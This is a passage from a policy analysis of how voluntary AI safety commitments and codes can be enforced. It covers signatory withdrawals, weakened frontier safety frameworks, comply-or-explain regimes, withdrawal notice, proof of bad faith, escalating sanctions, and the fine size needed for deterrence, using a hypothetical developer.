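The list of signatories has also become shorter. The European Commission listed 28 organisations that had signed the whole code in April 2026 and 21 by September, with eight names removed and one added. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, which may explain the departures, but the Commission gave no reason for them. The eight were small organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and no leading developer left. The code on AI-generated content had at least 180 signatories before the duties behind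 it took effect, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### What platforms dropped before the audits

The EU's disinformation code is a better test because the same companies chose their commitments twice, first when the code was purely voluntary and then when they knew independent auditors would check them. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the two sets of choices for eleven services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International had signed the code itself and wanted the platforms to do more.

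In 2022 the average service had subscribed to about 77 of the code's 132 measures. By January 2025 the average had fallen 31%, to about 53. Subscriptions to measures supporting fact-checkers fell by 64%, to those on political advertising by 55%, and to those helping researchers by 52%. But commitments to the website where signatories publish their reports fell by only 12%. This is roughly what the model predicts, since a company that expects an audit has the most reason to drop promises that are expensive to keep.

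Microsoft's LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several measures, which suggests that the audits mattered. It also complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were too open to interpretation. This complicates the prediction that enforcement produces vague promises, because a vague promise is much less convenient for a company when an auditor has to decide whether it was kept than when customers read it. Democracy Reporting International wasn't convinced by LinkedIn's explanation, because the code comes with specific indicators for each commitment.

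American politics had changed as well as the audits. Donald Trump had just returned to office, and Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programmes. But American politics can't easily explain the whole pattern, because Meta kept nearly all of its European fact-checking commitments while Google and Microsoft dropped theirs. Google, Microsoft and TikTok had a separate reason to leave the measures on political advertising, since they said they didn't allow it. TikTok agreed to keep some fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same.

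The 31% is a count of promises, and the platforms may not have been keeping all of them. Desmarais (2025) reports that the European Digital Media Observatory, a research network, found a "clear gap" between what the platforms had promised and the evidence that they had kept those promises in the first half of 2024. If Google had done little of what it promised fact-checkers, withdrawing the promise made little difference to them.

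### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

SB 53 gave companies a reason to make their safety frameworks vaguer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. It counted a commitment as weakened if the company had, for example, made it cover fewer risks, changed "will" to "may", or deleted it.

Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them. The share was 78% in revisions published before SB 53 took effect and 72% in those published afterwards. If the law had made companies write vaguer commitments, the share should have risen. Much of the weakening in 2026 also came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which isn't the document Anthropic uses to comply with the law. With Anthropic excluded from both periods, the share in Zhu's counts fell from 76% to 60%.

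These figures come from a small number of revisions, and Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused the difference. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The percentages also leave out 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's revision of April 2026, so it is hard to argue that Meta simply promised less.

Some individual changes are more worrying:

- Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, and its list of changes explains that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".
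- Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models in April 2026. The new text still bars release outside the company unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- xAI had set a numerical limit for release. A model had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, with a margin of security.

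Microsoft now reviews its framework less often, which is the clearest sign of a law weakening a promise, since SB 53 requires a review only once a year. But Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also covers more risks, with new sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI's old limit was lenient, because a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Still, an outsider could have run the test to check whether xAI was keeping its promise, which is much harder with the new wording.

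Companies were also making their promises vaguer before the law took effect. In September 2025 Google DeepMind changed its definition of when a model is dangerously good at speeding up AI research. The old definition gave doubling the pace of progress as an example, and the new one has no number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI added discretionary language in several places that year. They also warn that a company might simplify its public document while making its internal practice stricter.

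The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety, thought the documents had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The public would be worse off with longer documents that made fewer testable promises. However, the index doesn't show that the deadlines caused the weaknesses.

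In the model, the outcome depended on how much credit customers give a vague promise. They can't give it less credit for being vague if they don't know that it used to be firm. Zhu found that companies, in their own accounts of their revisions, didn't clearly identify 64% of the significant changes and didn't mention 30% of them even in general terms. Companies were clearer about the promises they had strengthened than about those they had weakened, although the gap nearly disappears if general mentions count. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every significant change, showing whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Companies would then gain less from making their promises vague, without any increase in fines.

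### One document for the law and another for ambition

Anthropic and OpenAI have each separated their legal promises from their wider ones. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, it said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond the law or differ from it. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause, without citing fear of penalties as a reason.

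OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and now offers as its framework under SB 53. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go further than the law.

This changes what outsiders can enforce. The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a clause in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke that clause today, it could argue that SB 53 no longer covers the clause, unless the new document repeats it. Similarly, if OpenAI wanted the state to be able to enforce a promise to monitor models during training, it would be safest to put that promise in the new document.

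A promise can also lose detail when it moves into the legal document. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to describe plans for security audits, including regular tests by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned". Zhu matches this to a passage in the compliance framework that says security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic may still be using the same testers, but it could now hire less distinguished ones without contradicting its text.

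Keeping two documents is still better than deleting everything the law doesn't require. Employees and journalists can hold Anthropic to the voluntary policy, and a false claim to follow it could still be deceptive. The main danger is confusion, because someone who hears that OpenAI must follow its safety framework may look up the wrong document.

### Canada's law on environmental claims

A Canadian law on environmental claims provides a comparison from outside technology. Bill C-59, passed in June 2024, requires companies to have proper support for such claims. Companies that break it can be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2025), a think tank that opposed the law.

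The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, immediately removed everything from its website and social media (Canada Climate Law Initiative, 2024). The group said it remained committed to reducing its environmental impact. The C.D. Howe Institute, another think tank, warned that investors would get less information as companies cut back their disclosures. People call it greenhushing when a company stays quiet about its environmental work to avoid trouble.

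The Canadian government eventually accepted part of the complaint. KVIA's *Canada says anti-greenwashing law prevents industry from 'speaking up'* reports that the government decided to pare back the law after companies told it their "good-faith efforts" were going unadvertised.

It is less clear that companies did less for the environment. Lisa DeMarco, a climate lawyer interviewed in National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, saw some companies refuse to disclose anything in response, but didn't think they had abandoned their climate policies. A researcher whose work helped inform the bill argues in Corporate Knights, a business magazine, that greenhushing isn't the problem companies claim. The Royal Bank of Canada and others blamed the law when they dropped climate commitments, but Amazon, Walmart and FedEx were weakening theirs too. A company that already wanted to drop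 an expensive target could use the law as an excuse.

This evidence consists of individual cases and the companies' own explanations, so it can't show how common the silence was. How companies respond also depends on what the law requires. Companies had to support some claims with an "internationally recognized methodology", and many didn't know what would qualify. An AI law that made companies prove that their safety tests work would create the same problem, because researchers often disagree about which tests work. Proving that they ran the tests they promised would be much easier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't respond as the Pathways Alliance did.

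### Fewer promises, or more half-kept ones

Supporters of enforcement can accept that some companies will promise less, because the promises that remain will be more informative. In the model, when there is no penalty, a hospital choosing between Tarn and Marsh learns nothing from their signatures. When there is a penalty, only Tarn signs, so the hospital knows which company uses outside testers. An adviser at the accounting firm KPMG made a similar argument about Canada in Investment Executive. The adviser said that so many companies had announced net-zero targets that having one was no longer much of an advantage, and that a working law would restore the advantage for those that could support their claims.

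A company that intends to keep its promises loses little from a penalty, and it gains if rivals can no longer get the same credit without keeping theirs. This may help explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including its fines. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

But better information mainly helps people who can choose which company to deal with. The hospital can avoid Marsh, but knowing that Marsh never signed doesn't help a stranger harmed by an attack planned with help from Marsh's model.

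A company outside a code may also do less than one that partly complies. Suppose embarrassment alone makes Tarn and Marsh each run half of the promised tests. Adding a penalty makes Tarn run all of its tests, but it makes Marsh leave the code and run none. The total number of tests is the same, but the company that finds safety easier now runs all of them. If Marsh's models are more dangerous than Tarn's, the public is worse off.

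Anthropic's history makes it a serious possibility that enforcement would lead companies to promise less. Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with its weapons filters and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If failing to pause had carried a large fine in 2023, Anthropic's lawyers might have removed the promise to pause before the policy was published. The public would have avoided a disappointment in 2026 but might have waited longer for the filters.

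Half-kept promises may not always help. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, did not cut their emissions faster than companies outside it, so a member that left to avoid a penalty might have polluted no more than before.

A law that applies to every developer removes much of the problem, because Marsh would have to test its models whether or not it signed anything. The objection remains strongest for promises that go further than any law, such as Anthropic's old promise to pause. No rule requires companies to make such promises, and fines for breaking them give companies a reason not to.

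## Must every element bind, and which sanction fits which breach?

Some companies that refuse a strict code would sign it if they could leave out an element or two. But a company that announces "we have adopted the code" is telling people that it follows all of it. So every element should bind unless the drafters write a softer rule into the code.

A voluntary code can take one of three main approaches. It can bind every signatory to every element. It can let a company declare exceptions when it signs, without giving reasons, and bind it only to the rest. Or it can use comply or explain, under which a company must either follow each element or publicly say which it does not follow and why.

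Partial adoption may get nine elements from a company that would otherwise accept none, but the company picks the missing one and will usually pick the most expensive, as the platforms did with fact-checking before the European audits. If the public list shows only names, the company also gets full credit for a partial promise. Listing the exceptions next to each name, as the European list does for xAI, which signed only one chapter, mostly solves this second problem.

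### Comply or explain in Britain

The UK Corporate Governance Code, written by the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sets out how the boards of listed companies should work. Companies must apply its broad principles but can depart from its more specific provisions. One provision is that a chair should not stay longer than nine years. According to the FRC, a company can keep its chair longer, but the stock market's Listing Rules require it to give its reasons. No official has to approve them, but shareholders can vote against the directors if the reasons don't convince them.

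Companies may therefore depart from the provisions, but they must explain why. An AI code not backed by law would need another way to make companies give that explanation.

According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), a company should explain non-compliance in plain language. It should give the background, make a convincing case for what it does instead, describe any risks and how it is reducing them, and say whether and when it will comply.

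The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) compares two explanations from companies that had not had an outsider review their board, as they should every three years. In the weak one, the company says an anonymous questionnaire was enough. In the stronger one, the company explains that its board kept changing, describes the internal reviews it ran instead, and says when it will decide what to do next. But its outside review had been due in 2021, and four years later it was promising only to make a decision. An AI developer could put off an outside test for just as long and give an equally good explanation.

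Many explanations are much worse. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examined how 245 large companies followed eight provisions between 1998 and 2004. The companies complied about 85% of the time, and more of them complied each year. But they didn't explain 17% of their departures, and most of the explanations they gave would have suited any company. Reuters, for instance, wrote in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered one "unnecessary at present". Companies tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they complied.

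Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, counted 537 departures and 438 explanations among large companies in 2004/5, and 253 departures and 208 explanations in 2011/12. Departures fell by more than half, but in both years there were about 18% fewer explanations than departures.

Shareholders could have punished this, but Arcot and colleagues found that they seemed indifferent to the quality of explanations. This was probably a mistake, because the quality of a company's explanation was a better guide to its returns than whether it complied. The finding is discouraging for an AI code, because shareholders have money at stake and a vote, while the people whom a safety test protects often have neither. An AI code that used "comply or explain" would need a body with the power to reject bad explanations.

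Companies can also avoid explaining by claiming to comply. In the FRC's yearly samples, the number of companies disclosing a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. Some of the fall reflected real improvement, since executive pensions used to cause many departures and only three companies had to explain theirs in 2025. But the FRC also found several companies that reported full compliance despite a clear departure. The FRC (2026) blames a culture of suspicion towards departures, which leads companies to declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve their shareholders better.

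The number of companies reporting departures rose again, to 39 out of 100, in the first review under a revised code, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The regulator welcomed the rise as a sign that companies were using the code's flexibility, but still found the quality of their explanations inconsistent. A fall in reported departures may therefore mean either that companies are behaving better or that they are admitting less.

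The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) noted that large companies followed 96% of the provisions that applied to them, and expressed doubt that gaining the last four points was worth the cost of stricter regulation. That is reasonable for provisions on board committees, but in an AI code the missing 4% could include the test for biological weapons.

### Elements that depend on one another, and elements that don't apply

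The four promises in the Joint Commitment depend on one another. A company that dropped the outside auditor would still keep the other three, but its board would hear about the controls only from company staff. Similarly, a code might require stricter safeguards for any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. A company that skipped the test would never trigger the safeguards, and it could truthfully say it had never failed to apply them when required.

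Every element should bind in a code like this. Declared exceptions are the worst choice, because a company could exempt itself from one element and make several others useless. Comply or explain can work if the company's alternative does the same job for the elements that depend on the one it replaces. For example, a company that can't find a suitable auditor might let a university team inspect its controls and report to the board. The company's statement that it considers its controls sufficient should not be enough.

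Other codes contain elements that make no sense for some signatories, so not every element should bind every signatory. The White House commitment on protecting model weights, for example, covered a few signatories that mostly didn't develop models. Canada's code solves this simply by stating which measures apply to each kind of company and binding each company to all of those. Declared exceptions would also work, since a company could write "we make no image generators." Comply or explain would produce dozens of statements like that one, and readers might miss the company that does make image generators and chose not to watermark the images.

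A company should not make the final decision about what applies to it. "We don't build frontier models" is a factual claim, and if it is false, it should be treated like a false claim of compliance. The EU code handles one version of this problem well. A company without systemic-risk models can still sign the safety chapter, but the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. Customers can then check whether the model they are buying is on the list.

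Most codes contain both elements that others depend on and elements that stand alone. A sensible code would make the first kind binding and apply "comply or explain" to the rest. It could also make more elements binding over time. Arcot and colleagues suggested that Britain could have made two provisions compulsory once more than 95% of companies followed them, because the few that didn't were the least likely to explain why.

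### Leaving the code

The European Commission mentions no notice period for leaving the EU code, which does little harm because the AI Act still applies. If a code has no law behind it, a right to leave immediately would undermine every promise in it, because a company could withdraw, release an untested model and sign again within days.

Treaties require notice of withdrawal. A country that leaves the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year's notice. Three months seems about right for an AI code. That would give a hospital time to question its supplier and start looking for another. A year would cover several generations of models and might discourage companies from signing.

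During those three months, any model the company releases should still meet the code. The company should also finish what it owes on earlier releases, such as a report that is not yet due, and leaving should not end an investigation already under way. The company could leave faster if the drafters rewrote the code, since it never agreed to the new text. If an element turned out to be dangerous, for example because published test results were helping attackers, the company should be able to suspend that element at once and say so, without leaving the code.

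Companies may also want to leave because their rivals have not made the same promise. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for dropping its implied promise to pause. Companies would do better to write this condition into the promise from the start, as TikTok did when it agreed to keep some fact-checking measures only if similar services did. Customers would then know how far they could rely on the promise, and the company could stop without breaking its word if a rival pulled out.

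### Proving bad faith

A company that breaks a promise may never have meant to keep it, but it may also have changed its mind or run out of money. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that a broken promise isn't enough to prove fraud. The court gave examples of further evidence that might be enough, such as never trying to keep the promise, or continuing to give assurances after it was clear that the promise wouldn't be kept.

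Documents from before the signature are the best evidence that a company did not intend to keep its promise. If the hypothetical developer Tarn cut the money for outside testing in May, then signed a code in June that promised outside testing, the budget would nearly prove this by itself. It would prove less if Tarn had moved the money to another department that was going to arrange the tests.

If no such documents exist, an investigator can look at what Tarn did after signing. Six months later, it may have contacted no testing firm, hired nobody and set no date. Outsiders can discover some of this without a court order, because few firms can test advanced models and a journalist can call them.

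An investigator can also ask what Tarn knew when it signed. Suppose its launch calendar left four days between the end of training and the release, and its engineers had told the executives that an outside test takes three weeks. Tarn might have planned to move the launch, but it should have to show some evidence of that plan.

It can be hard to tell what a large company intended. The policy director who signed the code may have fully intended to comply, while the head of product, who controls the budget, had never heard of it. Neither of them lied, but a cynical company could arrange this on purpose. A code could prevent this by requiring each signatory to file a short plan when it signs, giving a responsible person, a budget and a date for each element. Executives who approved a plan without any funding would struggle to claim later that they had meant to carry it out.

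The plan would also show how long to give a new signatory the benefit of the doubt. The European Commission assumed that signatories were acting in good faith during the EU code's first year. That is fair at first, but a company should lose the benefit of the doubt if after six months it can't show that it has taken any steps.

Tarn has broken the code whether or not it acted in bad faith, because the test is missing either way. Bad faith matters more in choosing a sanction. A reminder may be enough for a company that is behind schedule, but it is unlikely to work on one that never intended to run the test.

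### A ruling before a penalty

Tarn's bug bounty covers the software around its model but not the model's own behaviour. Tarn and its critics each have a reasonable case under the code's wording. OpenAI and The Midas Project had the same kind of dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The US Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 over how it disposed of toxic chemicals called PCBs. In 1995, an appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its rule but threw out the fine, because the company could not have known that reading from the text. A code could sensibly work the same way. An independent panel would decide what the clause means, publish its ruling and give Tarn perhaps thirty days to comply. Any penalty would come only after that.

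The panel should protect a company's reading of a clause only if it was reasonable and the company wrote it down before the dispute began. Otherwise every company could breach once without penalty, since a good lawyer can find ambiguity in almost anything. The panel should be less lenient with a company that had doubts and could have asked for a ruling earlier. If the clause is meant to prevent mass deaths, the company should follow the stricter reading until the panel decides, because a few weeks' delay would do less damage than a mistake.

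### Sanctions in rising order

| Sanction | Breach it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public correction | A late report or a careless claim | Costs the company little |
| Removal from the list of signatories | Refusing to correct a breach | The company may have wanted to leave |
| Loss of legal benefits | Claiming the code's advantages without following it | Works only where a law gives benefits |
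| Imposed audit | Repeated or hidden breaches | Needs competent auditors |
| Court order | A continuing breach that endangers people | Often slow |
| Fine | A serious breach that saved money, or bad faith | May be too small |
| Damages | A breach that caused somebody a loss | The victim has to prove the loss |

The body that runs a code can use the first two sanctions without legal backing, as the UN Global Compact does when it removes companies that don't report. The others need a statute or a contract. Loss of legal benefits is the mildest of these. In Europe, for example, the AI Office could stop accepting a company's signature as a simple way of showing compliance and ask the company for full evidence, as it does with companies that never signed.

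Damages come last because they can be the largest sanction, but their size depends on what the victim lost, not on how badly the company behaved. A small oversight can cause an enormous loss, and a company that signed in bad faith may happen to harm nobody. A court should therefore be able to award damages alongside any of the other sanctions.

The order of sanctions will not be right for every company. A small developer whose customers buy only from signatories might prefer a modest fine to removal from the list. The body should consider how much a sanction would harm the particular company before treating it as lenient.

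### Starting gently and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) give the best-known theory of how to use such a range of sanctions. They describe a pyramid with persuasion at the base and the harshest penalties at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does. They argue that a regulator with severe penalties available will rarely need to use them, because companies know what could come next. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* still recommends trying the gentler methods until they fail.

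*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls technical dialogues with companies the EU AI Office's "first tool of choice".

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main criticisms of the pyramid, including that some regulators deal with a company too rarely to escalate. This objection is weak for AI because the leading developers release several models a year, so a regulator can soon see whether a warning worked.

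The criticism about catastrophic risks is much stronger. If Tarn is about to release a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator that starts with a friendly letter may not get another chance to stop it. It should start by ordering Tarn to delay the release. The pyramid is better suited to late reports and vague disclosures, where a failed warning does little harm.

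Baldwin and Black also point out that the top of the pyramid may be unusable. Nobody believes a regulator that threatens to revoke a major power company's licence, because customers would lose electricity. A threat to ban an AI model that hospitals and banks use every day looks similarly hard to believe. But the American government shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days in 2026, so the threat is more believable than it was. A regulator could make it more believable still by stopping only new releases, which no customer depends on yet.

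Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants suggests that threats can also backfire. This is a reason not to mention harsh penalties in every letter, but it doesn't refute Ayres and Braithwaite, who want those penalties to stay in the background.

Messages get confused when several regulators deal with the same company, a problem Baldwin and Black call "white noise". OpenAI faces state lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and requests for information from the AI Office. Even if the AI Office is patient, OpenAI's lawyers will worry that anything the company tells it could end up in a Californian court, so the company may be less open in the dialogue than the theory assumes.

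Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, objects that the enforcement pyramid can be unfair. A company that causes widespread harm and then cooperates may receive a light penalty, while one that commits a minor breach and disputes it faces a heavy one. The regulator can avoid most of this unfairness by choosing the starting level according to the seriousness of the breach, then moving the company only a step or two from there based on how well it cooperates.

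Finally, a regulator that spends years in friendly talks with a company may start to see things the company's way. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal role. Critics ask whom such groups represent and worry that they would become "shadow regulators". An AI code could reduce that risk by letting a group such as The Midas Project demand a ruling on a disputed clause while leaving the choice of penalty to someone else.

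### How large a fine has to be

Suppose Tarn can gain $50 million by skipping outside tests and launching two months early, and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. If the fine is F, Tarn would pay 0.2 × F on average, which is more than the gain only if F is more than $250 million. In general, a fine deters a company when p × F is greater than G, where p is the chance of getting caught and G is the gain.

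Making Tarn hand over the $50 million when it is caught would not be enough, because it would keep the money four times out of five.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was about $50 billion. The maximum fines for a company of that size differ greatly between California and Europe.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
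|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion |
| Share of revenue | 0.002% | 3% |
| Average cost with a one-in-five chance of getting caught | $200,000 | $300 million |
| Enough to deter a $50 million gain? | No | Yes |

SB 53's fine for a single violation would not deter Tarn even if the violation were certain to be caught. The European maximum would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above about 3.3%, but regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Commission's usual fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, the average cost would be only $30 million and Tarn would skip the tests. The figure used here for the European maximum is somewhat too high, because the law uses the previous year's turnover and OpenAI's revenue has been growing fast.

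This calculation leaves out several things that could make the penalty larger. A court might count many violations, although it would take 250 at SB 53's maximum fine to reach $250 million. A regulator might suspend the model. If the model earned $100 million a month, a three-month suspension would cost Tarn $300 million, more than the fine needed to deter it. Customers might also leave, although investors seemed largely untroubled by what they learned about OpenAI in 2026.

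The fine is also less effective because the company pays it years later, when the executive who insisted on the launch may have collected a bonus and left. The formula compares the fine with Tarn's gain and leaves out the harm to others. If skipping the tests adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million, twice what Tarn gains.

Raising the chance of getting caught is often better than raising the fine, which is a good reason to impose an audit before a very large fine. If a yearly audit increased that chance from 20% to 80%, a fine of just over $62.5 million would be enough. Courts and politicians would find that easier to accept than $250 million, and an honest company that had misread a clause would have less to fear.

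### Tarn's case under each rule

Tarn has signed its code of ten elements and carried out nine. It has released two models without outside testing because it found the tests slow and expensive.

If every element binds, Tarn broke the code with the first release, even though it published a note about it. It probably broke a second element if the safety report is supposed to include the outside testers' findings. Because Tarn signed in good faith, the body running the code should first require a public correction and a date for testing both models. If Tarn refuses, the body should remove it from the list. If the missing tests concern weapons, a regulator with the power to stop the next release should do so.

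If the code allows declared exceptions, the result depends on whether and when Tarn declared this one. If Tarn declared it when signing, it has done nothing wrong, and the list shows nine elements beside its name. If it announced the exception only after the first release, it broke the code once, and the exception covers the second release. If it said nothing, it broke the code both times and may also have deceived its customers.

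Under comply or explain, Tarn has to give its reasons. "Slow and expensive" is honest but inadequate, because Tarn has offered no alternative, said nothing about the risk and set no date. The body should reject the explanation and give Tarn a month to improve it or do the tests. It might accept a temporary arrangement if Tarn showed that the only qualified firms were fully booked until March, had a separate internal team run the tests until then, and published that team's findings.

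Suppose investigators find emails in which Tarn's executives agreed, before signing, that they would never pay for outside tests. Tarn acted in bad faith under the first rule, and also under the second if it declared no exception. Under comply or explain, it could have planned to explain instead of testing, so the emails prove bad faith only if it also planned to hide the omission or invent a reason. If they prove bad faith, the body should skip the friendly warning and remove Tarn from the list, and a regulator with the power to fine Tarn should set the fine well above what it saved.

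Tarn's other failures are easier to judge because the choice of rule hardly affects them. Its safety report was four months late, which calls for a public correction the first time and an audit if it keeps happening. Its narrow bug bounty calls for a ruling but no penalty yet. If a reporter exposes the untested releases and Tarn gives notice a week later that it is leaving the code, it still has to answer for those releases. It must also have outsiders test anything it releases in the next three months, unless it has a valid exception or an accepted explanation.
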